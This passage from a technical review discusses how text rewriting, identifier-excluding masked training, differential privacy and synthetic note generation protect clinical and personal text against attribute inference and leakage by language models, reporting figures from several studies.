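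Rewriting has worked better, at least against attribute inference. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite synthetic comments, then had several models try to infer personal attributes from the results. They tested the guess-and-rewrite loop and their extension of it, TRACE, which also gives the rewriter the attacker's step-by-step reasoning and a list of the most revealing words. The table shows the share of attributes the models guessed correctly.

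| Attacker | Original text | Guess-and-rewrite loop | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.9% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.1% | 36.8% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 70.6% | 41.9% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.5% | 43.9% | 34.7% |

Stronger models recovered more than weaker ones from the same rewritten text, but the differences were smaller than on the original text. After the loop rewrote another synthetic collection, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro all had accuracies between 26% and 27%. One explanation is that rewriting left few usable clues for a better model to find. Some of the remaining correct answers were probably guesses.

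The outcome is less predictable when the attacking model can search the web. After AURA's rewriting, GPT-5.4-mini identified seven people, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash each identified two. A hospital or company that tested its release with only one of these models could badly underestimate the risk. Li and colleagues write that their results do not establish protection against arbitrary future models, and all the models used as attackers in these tests are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

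Changing the attacker matters less when the aim is to choose between sanitization methods. Oh and colleagues repeated their evaluation with two other models and got almost the same ranking of methods (rank correlation above 0.98). But a stable ranking doesn't limit how much a better model could recover from text sanitized with the best method.

### Training without predicting identifiers

A hospital can avoid releasing text by training a model on its notes and sharing only the model. Lukas and colleagues found that scrubbing the training text first stopped their attacks from recovering names. Scrubbing still leaves unusual words that may appear in only one patient's notes. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal, 2025) proposes a way of training BERT-style models that addresses both names and these unusual words.

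They first list everything that a tagger marks as a direct identifier, plus every word that occurs in only one patient's notes. In the medical records they used, 60% of distinct words occurred in only one patient's notes, but these made up less than 3% of the text. They then use masked-token training but never mask a word on the list, so the model is never trained to predict it. The listed words stay in the text, and the model still uses them as context when it predicts other words.

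In a test by Boutet and colleagues, a RoBERTa Large model with ordinary training never produced 92% of the identifiers. Replacing the direct identifiers with "X" raised that share to about 94%, but lowered the share of masked words that the model predicted correctly from 83% to 79%. With the new method, the model never produced about 99% of the identifiers, and Boutet and colleagues report that accuracy remained high.

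The 79% may not matter in practice, because all three versions of the model scored the same after further training to detect obesity-related illnesses and smoking status.

The method also defeated a membership inference attack. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of patients outside the training data, the attack detected 31% of the patients in the data after ordinary training, 27% after direct identifiers were replaced, and 2% with the new method. But the attack counts how many of a patient's unique words the model produces, and the method trains the model not to produce those words. An attack that measured how well the model predicted the rest of a note might do better.

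More seriously, the method blocks recovery in only one direction. If the model reads "Solberg came in with ___" during training and has to predict "angina", it may learn to associate the name with the illness. It would be unlikely to produce "Solberg", but someone who already knew the name could enter it and ask for the illness. Boutet and colleagues measured only whether the model produced identifiers, so their results don't rule this out. Removing the names from the text would prevent it but reduce accuracy somewhat.

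The list can also miss identifying combinations. "Retired", "harbor" and "pilot" may each occur in several patients' notes even if only Solberg's note has all three. The researchers also tried lists with longer phrases, but these miss clues that are spread across a note. They describe the method as a practical step without formal guarantees.

### What differential privacy covers

Differential privacy has a formal guarantee that holds regardless of what an attacker knows or how good the attacker's model is. During training, the developer limits how much each example can change the model's parameters and adds random noise to the combined change. The usual guarantee for this kind of training is slightly weaker than the e^ε limit introduced earlier, because it allows a small probability, δ, that the limit fails.

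The strength of the protection also depends on what counts as a record. If each note counts separately, a patient with four notes is protected only as a group of four records. With ε = 1, that patient's factor is about 55 instead of 2.7.

Differential privacy works well at preventing models from copying their training data. *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models* (Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers planted five invented secrets in a collection of Yelp reviews. A model trained without differential privacy reproduced four of them, while a model trained with it at ε = 4 reproduced none, even when a secret had appeared 100 times.

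The noise can make a model much less useful, especially when there are few examples to average it over. Boutet and colleagues trained RoBERTa Large on 928 medical records with ε = 8. The model produced few identifiers but predicted only about half of the masked words correctly.

Adding noise to the text itself can be even more destructive. Li and colleagues tested a method that replaces each word with a randomized prediction and gives each word a separate privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, no attacker identified anyone in the 53 interviews, but none of the fact pairs survived. At ε = 140, readers could recover 59.3% of the pairs, and the attackers identified between four and ten people. The guarantee is meaningless at that setting, since e¹⁴⁰ has 61 digits.

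### Artificial notes from a private model

A hospital could release synthetic notes written by a model instead of the model itself. Sarkar and colleagues tested this with 1,304 clinical notes that contained realistic substitute identifiers. They fine-tuned three language models with differential privacy, removed identifiers from each note's key phrases, and had the models write a new note from those phrases. The table shows how many notes, on average, had an identifier reappear in their synthetic version.

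| Model | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 32 | 30 | 29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 13 | 16 | 19 | 25 |
| GPT-2 Large | 15 | 20 | 28 | 49 |

Sarkar and colleagues conclude that differentially private training isn't enough to meet the HIPAA standard. They explain that the guarantee hides whether a whole note was in the training data but doesn't keep a particular word out of the output.

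The model may instead have inferred many of the leaked identifiers from the prompt. In one example, the original patient "continues to work at Alaska Air". The filter left "continues to work at Alaska" in the key phrases, and the model wrote that the patient worked at Alaska Airlines. Any model trained on text about airlines could make that inference without having trained on the note. Llama 3.1 leaked about as much with differential privacy as without it, which fits this explanation. Running the same prompts through models that had never trained on the notes would show how many of the leaks were inferred this way, but the study doesn't include that test.

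With differential privacy, the number of GPT-2's notes that contained leaks fell from 49 to 15. But its notes also included only about 5% of the key phrases, compared with 24% without it, so GPT-2 may have leaked less because it followed the prompts less. Llama 3.1 included about 20% with or without differential privacy. The researchers measured usefulness only by the share of key phrases included and by similarity to the real notes. They did not ask clinicians to judge the synthetic notes, and they did not train other models on them.

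Differential privacy also doesn't protect the notes used in the prompts. It limits what the trained model reveals about its training notes, but here the hospital prompts the model with phrases from a real patient's note and publishes the output. When the researchers left identifiers in the key phrases, the number of affected notes for Llama 3.1 at ε = 1 rose from 27 to 293. Even with identifiers removed, a synthetic note built from Solberg's symptoms, job and family is closer to a rewrite of Solberg's record than to a note about an invented patient. Prompts that don't depend on individual records, such as "write a cardiology note", would avoid this problem but give the hospital less control over what the notes cover.

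Differential privacy leaves population patterns intact because they barely depend on any one patient's note. Someone could still apply those patterns to Solberg's scrubbed note if the hospital released that too. If the hospital released only synthetic notes that don't correspond to real patients, there would be no note of hers to apply them to, but researchers couldn't follow real patients over time or check a surprising result against the original records.
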